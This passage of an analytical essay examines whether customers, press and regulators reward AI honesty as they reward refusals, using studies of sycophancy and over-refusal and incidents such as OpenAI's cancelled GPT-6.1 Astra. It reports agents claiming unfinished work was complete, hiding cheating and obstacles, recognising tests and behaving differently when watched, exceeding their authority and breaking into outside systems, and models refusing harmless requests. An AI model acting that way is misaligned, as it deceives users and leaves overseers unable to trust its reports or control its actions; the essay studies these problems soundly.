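All of these scores assume that models behave the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose a model is honest 95 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 60 percent of the time when it does not. If it suspects a test in 80 percent of test cases and 10 percent of real ones, it will score 88 percent on the test but be honest about 64 percent of the time in real use. Training could widen this gap by teaching the model to recognize tests better, which would raise its score without making it more honest with customers.

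Recent models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often do so, even when it did not say so. He agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting results much, and predicted that later models would recognize tests more often and mention it less. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, notes that two of Anthropic's measures conflicted. One, which Anthropic believed, showed the model mentioning tests more often than its recent predecessors, while the other indicated the opposite.

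Counting how often a model mentions being tested therefore only partly measures its awareness of tests. Anthropic has also looked for unspoken awareness in the model's internal activity. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the company's researchers suppress the internal signals of that awareness and study the effect. If a model lies more often with the signals suppressed, its ordinary test score overstated its honesty. A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check, because Mythos 5.1 is one of the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what that reasoning contains.

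Refusal tests have the same problem in a milder form. For a single request, a tester can send exactly the message a criminal would, and the model has no other information. It is much harder to fake a week of work at a bank, with realistic files, colleagues and mistakes. A model may recognize even a short test as a test, which is why Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company" in their prompts.

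### What an outsider can verify

An outsider can now test whether a model will contradict a simple fact under pressure. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of their examples, and the method requires only the ability to ask the model questions. Scale Labs uses it to compare models from competing companies. Developers can therefore demonstrate this part of honesty, and customers can make the comparisons that would let an honest developer win business from a dishonest one. A developer could train its model on the public examples, but the unpublished ones provide some protection against that.

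Outsiders can also check what an agent says about its own work if they design the task. They can ask for something impossible, or leave the solution in the files, and then compare the agent's report with a log of what it did. The log reduces the need to infer what the agent believes. Auditors could use such tests, but the tests take more skill and money than sending a list of forbidden requests, and they cover only tasks where the tester knows what an honest report would say.

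Honesty is hardest to demonstrate when nobody can check a model's answers. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone operator who sees the same laser measurements as the AI system but cannot interpret them, and so cannot check the system's answers about the shape of an object ahead. Good answers to other questions would not prove that these were honest. Nor would they prove that a model is honest about its own goals, or that it behaves honestly when it is confident that no one is testing it. Developers can look for evidence inside the model, but most outsiders cannot, and the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested still make too many mistakes to establish whether a model is honest.

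No test can prove that a model will always refuse either, since someone may later find a new way around its training. But one forbidden answer is usually enough to show a failure, while showing dishonesty requires evidence that a false statement was a lie and not a mistake.

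## What users and business customers reward

Tests that reveal a dishonest model give developers a commercial reason to improve it only if customers care about the result. The incentive claim assumes that customers, like regulators and the press, ask for refusals and do little to reward honesty. Research on how people respond to AI models mostly contradicts the idea that customers want refusals, but gives some support to the idea that they do little to reward honesty.

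### Users tend to leave after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated how a chatbot's refusal changes the chance that the user will write again. A company could measure this effect by answering forbidden requests for some users and refusing the same requests for others, but it would have to give out harmful answers on purpose. Kireyev instead relied on the fact that chatbots' replies vary partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. The study used this variation in two large collections of real conversations, adjusting for what users asked and how risky it was.

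The study covered 15 models, some in more than one set of conversations, and 13 of the combinations of model and conversation set had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and smaller for two later versions.

Users of one older model, Koala-13B, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted estimate of the refusal's own effect was only about 3 points. People who send risky requests tend to leave early whatever the model replies.

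These figures don't show how many customers a company would lose. Ending a conversation is much less drastic than canceling a subscription, the models are old, and many of the users were enthusiasts or testers. Some were also people a developer might not want as customers. In one set of conversations with GPT-3.5, 78 percent of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

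Studies of people's stated preferences also find that they prefer answers to refusals. Kireyev cites an analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies. Replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for ordinary replies, although the analysis did not adjust for differences between the requests. The roughly 480 participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) consistently preferred a full answer to any kind of refusal, but they reacted better to refusals that came with an explanation.

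### Developers work to refuse less

Developers have responded to this pressure. According to *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of excessive refusal, the makers of Llama, ChatGPT and Gemini all consider it a fault when a model refuses a request it could have answered safely. One of OpenAI's examples is a shop owner who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them. Researchers also train models to avoid this fault. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), one automatic grader scores answers to harmless requests for helpfulness while another penalizes refusals. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 blocked far fewer requests than its predecessor suggests that the company sees fewer refusals as a selling point.

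A model that rarely makes mistakes can still annoy many harmless users. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and that a model refuses 99 percent of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It will refuse 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91 percent of its refusals will go to people who meant no harm. Halving the error rate on harmless requests would spare almost 5,000 of them without letting through any more harmful ones.

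Making refusals more precise takes staff and computing time, so customers who want fewer refusals can still push developers to spend more on refusal work. This fits the claim that refusal work gets a lot of attention, but not the idea that customers demand refusals. Pressure to refuse dangerous requests has to come mainly from other sources, such as regulators, the press or the developer's own staff.

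### Businesses want control over refusals

Businesses that build products on someone else's model also complain about refusals. Kireyev points out that companion apps, role-play sites and customer-service bots usually cannot change when the underlying model refuses. They can switch to another developer, but that also changes the product's quality, speed and cost. An older study of a bank's chatbot, which Kireyev cites, suggests that customers have little patience. About 45 percent of long-term abandonments came after a single exchange in which the chatbot failed to make progress. Those failures were not necessarily refusals, but a customer trying to move money might react similarly to a refusal.

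Businesses also have reasons to want some refusals. Air Canada had to compensate a passenger for what its chatbot told him, and a retailer would not want its chatbot to write insults or campaign speeches under the company's logo. Such output would not be a disaster for the public, so the retailer's wishes overlap only partly with a developer's rules on weapons and cyberattacks. Training that makes a model harder to trick helps with both, but a better set of test questions about nerve agents does almost nothing for the retailer.

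A computer security firm may want fewer refusals, because its staff need to write and study attack code. Anthropic serves this kind of customer through programs that vet organizations seeking access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Businesses therefore seem to want control over what a model refuses more than they want refusals in general. This conclusion is based on what businesses stand to gain or lose, and surveys of what they ask for when they sign contracts would be better evidence.

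### Flattering answers get better ratings

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But in 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that the human ratings used to train models could favor answers that agreed with the user, even when those answers were no more truthful.

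Later experiments measured whether flattery also makes people trust a model and want to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute, such as a conflict with relatives, and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either supported or criticized them. The table shows how much higher participants rated the supportive AI.

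| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Live conversation (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% | 9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% | 8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | 6% | 9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% | 13% |

The differences are modest, and the comparison probably overstates flattery's appeal. The researchers told the critical chatbot in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked being condemned, and might have been just as happy with a fair-minded chatbot as with a flattering one. The study also measured stated intentions, and many people who say they would return to a product never do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an extended version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

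*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a fairer comparison. In one study, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6 percent, well above the one-third expected by chance. The people who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but not significantly more likely than others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice. Nearly half chose one of the other two, so a developer with a less flattering model would still have potential customers.

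Flattery seems to bring little extra reward once a model is fairly agreeable. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, and they gave the default version no special instructions. They first measured how often each version validated users, and how often it answered factual questions correctly after a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

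| Version | Replies that validated the user | Correct answers after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 50% | 82% |
| Default | 78% | 60% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 45% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94% | 9% |

The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three political questions with one of the versions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the default version averaged 4.41 and 4.26. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the default on any rating.

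If other models resemble this one, a developer gains little by making its product more sycophantic but risks losing approval by making it less so. Too much sycophancy can also provoke a public backlash, as it did when OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o and then withdrew it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust when the AI was also very friendly, because people found the combination insincere or manipulative.

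Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the accuracy-first version's disagreement or its tone. If tone was the problem, a developer might be able to make a model more honest without losing approval by teaching it to disagree more gracefully. Participants also rated conversations about opinions, while the accuracy scores came from separate factual tests. The study therefore does not show that people would prefer an answer they knew to be wrong.

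People may reward flattery because they mistake it for honesty. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues described the supportive AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, they concluded that people both preferred sycophantic AI and showed "blindness" to it. In this respect honesty behaves like a credence good, one whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using it, so a customer who wants honest advice and believes she is getting it has no reason to switch.

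These experiments apply less well to the programmer with the half-converted software. She may enjoy a cheerful report from her coding agent, but she will eventually need the program to work. A person who asks whether he was right to argue with his brother, by contrast, may never learn that the advice was bad.

### Admitting ignorance lowers satisfaction

An honest model sometimes has to admit it does not know the answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to this in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers that were true or deliberately false. For some participants, two or four of these answers were replaced with a statement that the AI was unable to answer.

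Participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones, and least satisfied when the AI gave no answer. On a five-point scale, true and false answers together averaged nearly two points higher than non-answers, while true answers averaged only about three-quarters of a point higher than false ones. Participants preferred false answers to no answer even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

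When the AI left only two of the 18 questions unanswered, giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with a non-answer from 1.23 to 1.91. When it left four unanswered, the improvement was not statistically significant. Participants also did not consider its other answers more accurate than those of an AI that always answered, although a system that declines when it is unsure might well deserve more trust when it does answer.

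The participants had nothing at stake. Someone deciding whether to take two medicines together might prefer no answer to a doubtful one, especially after a bad experience. The study also tested a complete failure to answer, which is less useful than an agent admitting that it finished half a job and needs help with the rest.

Confident wording has a more mixed effect. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less confident in a model's answers and less reliant on them. Relying less on a doubtful answer is appropriate, but a developer that measured only reliance would count it as a loss. They also cite studies in which advisers who expressed uncertainty were not necessarily judged less favorably, and those whose confidence varied from one prediction to the next could even seem more expert. Users might similarly come to value a well-calibrated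 model if they could see how often its confident answers were right.

### Paying for accuracy does not always pay for honesty

Businesses have obvious reasons to pay for fewer errors, and developers can compete on error rates. This rewards honesty only when customers count dishonesty as an error. Suppose a company gives two hypothetical agents 1,000 jobs each. A failure that an agent admits costs $100 to fix, while one that it reports as a success costs $2,000, because the company discovers it only after other work depends on it.

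| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed jobs | 50 | 30 |
| Failures it admitted | 45 | 5 |
| Failures it reported as successes | 5 | 25 |
| Total cost of failures | $14,500 | $50,500 |

Agent B is better at the work, so a company that compared failure rates would choose it. Choosing Agent A would save the company $36,000, but the company would learn this only by checking the jobs each agent reported as successful. Without those checks, B would look even better than it is, because the company would know about 45 of A's failures but only 5 of B's. A customer that penalizes reported failures gives developers a reason to sell agents that hide them.

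Customers who judge a model only by its wrong answers can also reward needless refusal. Nahar and colleagues describe a test in which a large version of Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of made-up facts among the answers it attempted, but wrongly declined about 57 percent of the questions that had answers.

Still, demand for accuracy also encourages honesty to some extent. If the company in the example checked every job thoroughly, an agent would gain nothing by concealing a failure. Demand for accuracy encourages honesty less when checking is expensive, as it increasingly is when agents take on longer and more open-ended work.

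### What one expert user found

Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 Redwood Research post on misbehavior in current models is the fullest account of this problem from a customer's side. It is based mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, he found that Opus 4.5 quite consistently stopped before finishing and then claimed to be done. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially where nobody could easily see whether they were complete. Its reports often included long lists of things it had done, sometimes with check marks.

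In one case, Greenblatt asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of handling several operations at once. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it had not.

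Other failures were also mainly omissions. An agent setting up new computers ran a script that failed with error messages, then reported only that the job was done. Another agent, combining several solutions to a problem, did not mention that one of them got its high score by cheating, although it recognized the cheating as soon as he asked. The closest thing to an outright lie came from a safeguard he had built. An agent could stop only after printing a statement that it had completed the whole task and its checklist, and it sometimes printed the statement when it was false.

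To get more honest work from AI agents, Greenblatt wrote checklists, divided tasks into smaller ones and had other agents review the results. The reviewers helped, but misleading reports sometimes convinced them too. Measures tailored to particular faults solved about 80 percent of one problem and 50 percent of another, but made the work slower and the results more bloated. His effort shows that some customers want honest agents enough to put in extra work and accept these drawbacks. It also shows why a less expert customer might not know that anything was wrong.

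### Which faults commercial pressure might fix

Greenblatt sees a 70 percent chance that the behavior he saw will improve greatly within a year, though that could mean only that it stops being one of the main obstacles to using the models. He sees about a 45 percent chance that it will almost disappear in that time. Both estimates are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he used. He is more confident that models will stop quitting early than that they will stop overselling their work. He also thinks similar behavior is very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it.

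These predictions differ because developers gain different things from fixing each fault. Agents that quit early annoy customers and slow down the developer's own research, so developers have strong reasons to train the habit away. The effect on honesty elsewhere depends on how they do it. A developer could pay experts to grade valuable tasks that are fairly easy to check, which would improve the model on those tasks and perhaps nowhere else. Or it could find a training method whose effects spread broadly, which Greenblatt thinks would mostly solve the problem unless models were deliberately working against their developers. The first approach would satisfy customers as long as they could not see the remaining faults.

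Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives will help, possibly a lot, but will not solve the problem. He also allows that companies may fail to fix faults even when fixing them would be profitable. Persistent dishonesty would therefore not show that demand for honest agents is weak, because it could also come from technical difficulty or bad management.

One expert's experience cannot show how common these faults are. Greenblatt often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on problems near the limit of their abilities, and he expects people who closely supervise agents on ordinary programming to see less of this behavior. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less. His tasks also changed around when Opus 4.6 came out, so his comparison of the two models is uncertain.

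One reader of the post on the Redwood Research site raised the more basic question of how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot judge how good its work is. Greenblatt acknowledges that many of his examples could involve a lack of ability. The cases where an agent admitted an omission as soon as he asked are harder to explain that way, although they do not prove that the agent was aware of the omission when it wrote its report. Another reader reported that agents in AI Village, a project where groups of agents work in public, had similarly cheated in a hacking challenge by simply marking its tasks as completed.

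Anthropic's tests of later models fit the forecast so far. Dishonest code summaries and false claims to have finished, which customers notice and complain about, have become less common. Mythos 5.1 still usually failed to tell the user when it had relied on a leaked answer, which is a subtler problem.

The improvement may be smaller than these tests suggest. Greenblatt argues that models misbehave most on tasks near the limit of what they can do, and that limit moves as models improve. A fixed test gets easier for each new model, so scores can improve even if the model is just as misleading on the harder jobs customers now give it. He also found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 considerably less honest in use than he had expected from their system cards. To test his forecast fairly, which runs to April 2027, researchers would need to give newer agents work as hard for them as his was for Opus 4.5, and have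 experts check what the agents left out of their reports.

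## What developers changed after incidents and press coverage

Customers can't complain about a false report they never notice, but a public incident can reveal the same fault to millions of people. Developers' responses to such incidents are a rough test of the incentive claim. If outsiders reward only refusals and misuse safeguards, developers should respond quickly and thoroughly to misuse scandals, but slowly or superficially when their models mislead people.

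The table compares two cases of each kind. All four are famous, which biases the comparison because it leaves out faults that developers quietly fixed or ignored.

| Case | What failed | Who exposed it | Who demanded action | Speed of response | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas | Users and AI experts | The same critics | Within three days of the full release | Withdrew the update and promised new tests |
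| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model misreported its work and exceeded its authority | OpenAI's own testers | No known outside demand about this model | Before release | Canceled the release and planned more training |
| Grok images, January 2026 | The chatbot made sexual images of real people, including children | Public reports | Ofcom, the British regulator | Further restrictions reported nine months later | Restricted what users could generate |
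| Espionage with Claude, September 2025 | Hackers got the model to help them break into organizations | Anthropic | A committee of the US House of Representatives sought testimony | Account bans over about ten days | Banned the accounts and improved detection |

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model praised almost any idea users proposed and supported delusions and destructive plans. Users, AI experts and former executives complained. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

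By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The company withdrew the new version within days because it told people what they wanted to hear, which suggests that at least some people outside the industry demand honesty.

But the fault came partly from another kind of customer demand. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

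A hypothetical example shows how changes that look harmless alone can together favor flattery. Suppose answers are at first scored only by the main signal, which gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 5. Two changes then each add a signal that gives the candid answer 4 points and the flattering one 9. If each new signal has a weight of 20 percent, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 7.2 points to 5.8, so testing each change separately would find no problem. Together they cut the main signal's weight to 60 percent, and the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.4.

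User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its written principles for model behavior discouraged sycophancy and its staff had discussed the risk. Managers chose the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

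OpenAI's description of its other release tests is some of the most direct evidence for the first part of the incentive claim. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucinations and deception, but had used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. OpenAI's account of its own motives is not independent evidence, but the admission was embarrassing, so the company had little reason to invent it.

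The admission does not explain why OpenAI had arranged its tests this way. The company describes its process for reviewing general behavior as less formal than its process for established safety risks. It also promised to block future launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when it could not measure them precisely. That promise suggests that OpenAI had arranged its tests this way partly because such problems are hard to measure, as the incentive claim would predict. But OpenAI also says it had not focused on how many people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice.

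### The release OpenAI canceled

Almost 17 months later, OpenAI seems to have acted on that promise. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its most advanced model, in October 2026, but dropped the plan in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some of them, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back for instructions.

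Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". The second fault closely resembles that of the coding agent that reports a half-finished conversion as complete. Poor honesty results can therefore contribute to stopping a release, even though no law sets a limit on false reports.

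Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as better at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. That improvement fits Ryan Greenblatt's expectation that developers would fix early quitting before misleading reports. Jain told the *Journal* that it was difficult to keep an agent within its authority while still letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards an agent for getting past obstacles might even encourage it to hide the ones it could not get past, although OpenAI had not yet established the cause when it canceled the release.

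Deception may not have been the decisive fault. By September, OpenAI's agents had broken into several outside organizations' systems, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists Australia's public health insurance system among them. After these incidents, a model that used outside services without permission would have been risky to release even if it described its actions truthfully. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had also asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. The public evidence cannot show how OpenAI weighed these concerns, since it comes mainly from one company official who spoke to one newspaper.

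OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behavior. It intended to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so the decision meant losing one release rather than the whole investment.

### How the next model was different

On November 17, less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

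The new model did not clearly improve on honesty. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it released a successor that was worse in this respect. GPT-6.2 could still be much better than the canceled GPT-6.1, but the quoted finding doesn't compare the two.

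Both new models had also become easier to jailbreak. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models would refuse, which thezvi describes as a partial fix, but it released them with a known decline in honest reporting. This is close to what the incentive claim predicts, and the comparison is fairer than most because it involves the same company and the same models at the same time.

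There are other explanations for the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity, so a successful jailbreak could have led to serious attacks. Changing which requests a model refuses may also be much quicker than teaching it to mention every obstacle. OpenAI may have tried to correct the omissions and failed. Whatever the reason, customers got a model whose refusals OpenAI had repaired but whose reports had become less complete.

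OpenAI had tested for deception before it canceled GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, includes tests of deception in coding and of behavior when a search tool is broken. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October 7 update on two other OpenAI models, adds a section called "Blocker Deception", as does OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes checking whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that prevent them from finishing a task. The October 7 section appeared only nine days after the news about GPT-6.1, so OpenAI may well have developed the test before the news.

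OpenAI also gives some reason to trust such tests as a basis for release decisions. In a study of whether models respected warnings, it found that models that scored better in testing also tended to behave better in real use. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved well only when watched. But the study did not cover honest reporting, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor.

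### Grok and the British regulator

Change came slowly in the misuse case with the most legal pressure. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make and share sexual images of real people, including children. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. At the start of the month, X publicly put responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

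In October, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. If it has reasonable grounds to think X did, it must send the company its provisional findings and let it respond before deciding. Ofcom had examined, among other things, how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X handled the reports. These are duties of a social network, so X could satisfy Ofcom on all of them without Grok's developer changing how it trains the model.

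According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, had added further restrictions to the separate Grok app. They stop people in Britain from viewing, generating or sharing pornography in the app, and stop companion characters from having sexually explicit conversations. Reuters had previously found that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented. A restriction that applies in one country suggests that the company was responding to that country's regulator more than changing its view of what its model should do.

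During the investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts could reach pornography on X without proving that their owners were adults. X fixed the problem, which had little to do with Grok. In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Grok did not get a quick and complete fix, even though the failure was visible, the victims were obvious and the possible fine was a tenth of revenue. It should have been one of the easiest cases if outside demand reliably led developers to improve refusals. The company involved may matter more than whether the problem is honesty or misuse, since OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days without waiting for an official investigation.

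### A hacking campaign that used Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organizations. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September. It banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and the authorities, and developed new classifiers to detect similar activity. A US House committee later asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify.

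Anthropic responded faster than X, but it had found the problem itself, and the remedy was fairly simple because it could remove the attackers without changing the product for anyone else. It also had a commercial reason to publish the story, which presented the company as vigilant and its model as powerful.

In the same case, Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated its results to the hackers and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. These false claims slowed the attackers down. Making agents report more accurately would help honest customers, but it would also make the agents more useful to anyone who got past their refusals, so it could increase the need for misuse safeguards.

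### Why the remedies differ

The two misuse cases led mainly to restrictions and bans, while OpenAI's responses to sycophancy and deception included plans to change training. After the GPT-4o rollback, the company said it would refine its core training methods, and after canceling GPT-6.1, it planned further reinforcement learning. These responses fit the faults, since a company can often block a forbidden image or suspend a hacker without withdrawing the product, but no filter reliably detects when an agent has left something important out of its report.

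A developer that finds a dishonest model just before launch may therefore have to choose between delaying the release and accepting the fault. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 but released GPT-6.2 with a smaller or different set of faults. The GPT-4o case was unusual because OpenAI had a better version to restore. Developers can remedy misuse quickly, which makes its critics easier to satisfy than people who complain about dishonesty, even if those critics are no more numerous or influential.

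### The work that followed the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of OpenAI's response was to contain its models and watch them more closely. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, and that it then paused new training for two weeks, isolated its test environments better and added monitoring.

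OpenAI also listed stronger alignment training and stricter alignment thresholds among the changes, and it held back some larger training runs until August 28. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the pause as a response to capabilities that might be outrunning safety and alignment work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own measures were good enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public, so their statements may have been meant partly for investors.

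Containment limits the damage from a dishonest model without making it more honest. The alignment work may have done more, because OpenAI stated in September that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorized limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the breach. If so, the improvement did not last, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed in the same respect within weeks. This suggests that one round of work after an incident does not fix the problem in later models. Developers may have to keep funding the work long after reporters and officials have lost interest.

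### When dishonesty becomes news

The press does report on dishonest models. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the GPT-4o rollback "a big story" and wrote that several journalists had already contacted him about it. He also thought it notable that OpenAI had published an explanation on its news site. GPT-4o's sycophancy was easy to report because anyone could give ChatGPT a terrible idea and show readers how it praised the idea.

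The canceled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra was news in itself, so reporters did not need a victim or a striking transcript. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarized the reasons more bluntly than Jain had. Jain's comments about how the model reported its work do not establish that it lied, because they leave open whether it represented those reports as false. The stronger wording may help readers grasp the problem, but it makes a candid admission more damaging to the developer.

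Some coverage has appeared without a canceled launch. On September 17, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) covered cases in which models had made up information and hidden from testers. OpenAI disclosed these cases after two months of news about its agents. In the same disclosures, it warned that the industry could not responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. An isolated test result might have received less attention.

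Coverage of GPT-6.2 Astra is weak evidence of this. In its story about the release, Bloomberg explained why OpenAI had dropped the previous model and discussed the security incidents. It did not mention that the new model was more likely to leave obstacles out of its reports, though thezvi's specialist blog did. Other news organizations may have covered the finding, and one launch story has room for only a few facts, but a similar fault had made headlines in September, when it helped stop a release.

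These examples suggest that dishonesty becomes news when it is linked to an event, such as a withdrawn product or a warning from the company. They can't show whether the press treats misuse differently, because a failed refusal may also go unreported unless it harms someone. A better test would take every fault that developers disclosed over a year, sort the faults into dishonesty and misuse, and count how many of each reached general news outlets. The two groups would have to be similar in severity, or the comparison would mostly measure that instead.

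Press coverage of hidden dishonesty mostly puts pressure on the companies that test for it. Outsiders discovered the problems with GPT-4o and Grok by using them, but the public learned about deception in GPT-6.1 Astra only because OpenAI had tested for it and then confirmed what it found. A rival that ran no such tests would not have had to explain a canceled launch or face headlines about lying.

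## Proposals to reward honesty

Some proposals would require every developer to test for deception, so that none gains an advantage by not testing. Others would help outsiders run tests or fund better methods.

| Proposal | Who acts | What they observe | What the developer stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty results in every system card | Developers, or regulators who require it | Scores on named tests | Reputation |
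| Wider reporting of deception | Regulators | Descriptions and rates of deceptive incidents | Official scrutiny, and penalties for hiding incidents |
| A truthfulness standard | Certifiers before release, adjudicators afterward | Whether statements were negligently false | A certificate that customers may demand |
| Liability for what a model says about its own actions | Injured customers and courts | The agent's report and the log of its actions | Damages |
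| Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers | Benchmark makers | Right, wrong and declined answers | Rank on leaderboards |
| Audits with unseen tests | Independent auditors | Replies to tests the developer has never seen | A clean or a damaging report |
| Conditions on public purchasing | Government agencies | Conduct on the agency's own trial tasks | Contracts |
| Prizes and grants | Foundations and governments | Research results | Money, mostly for outside researchers |

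### Publishing results and reporting incidents

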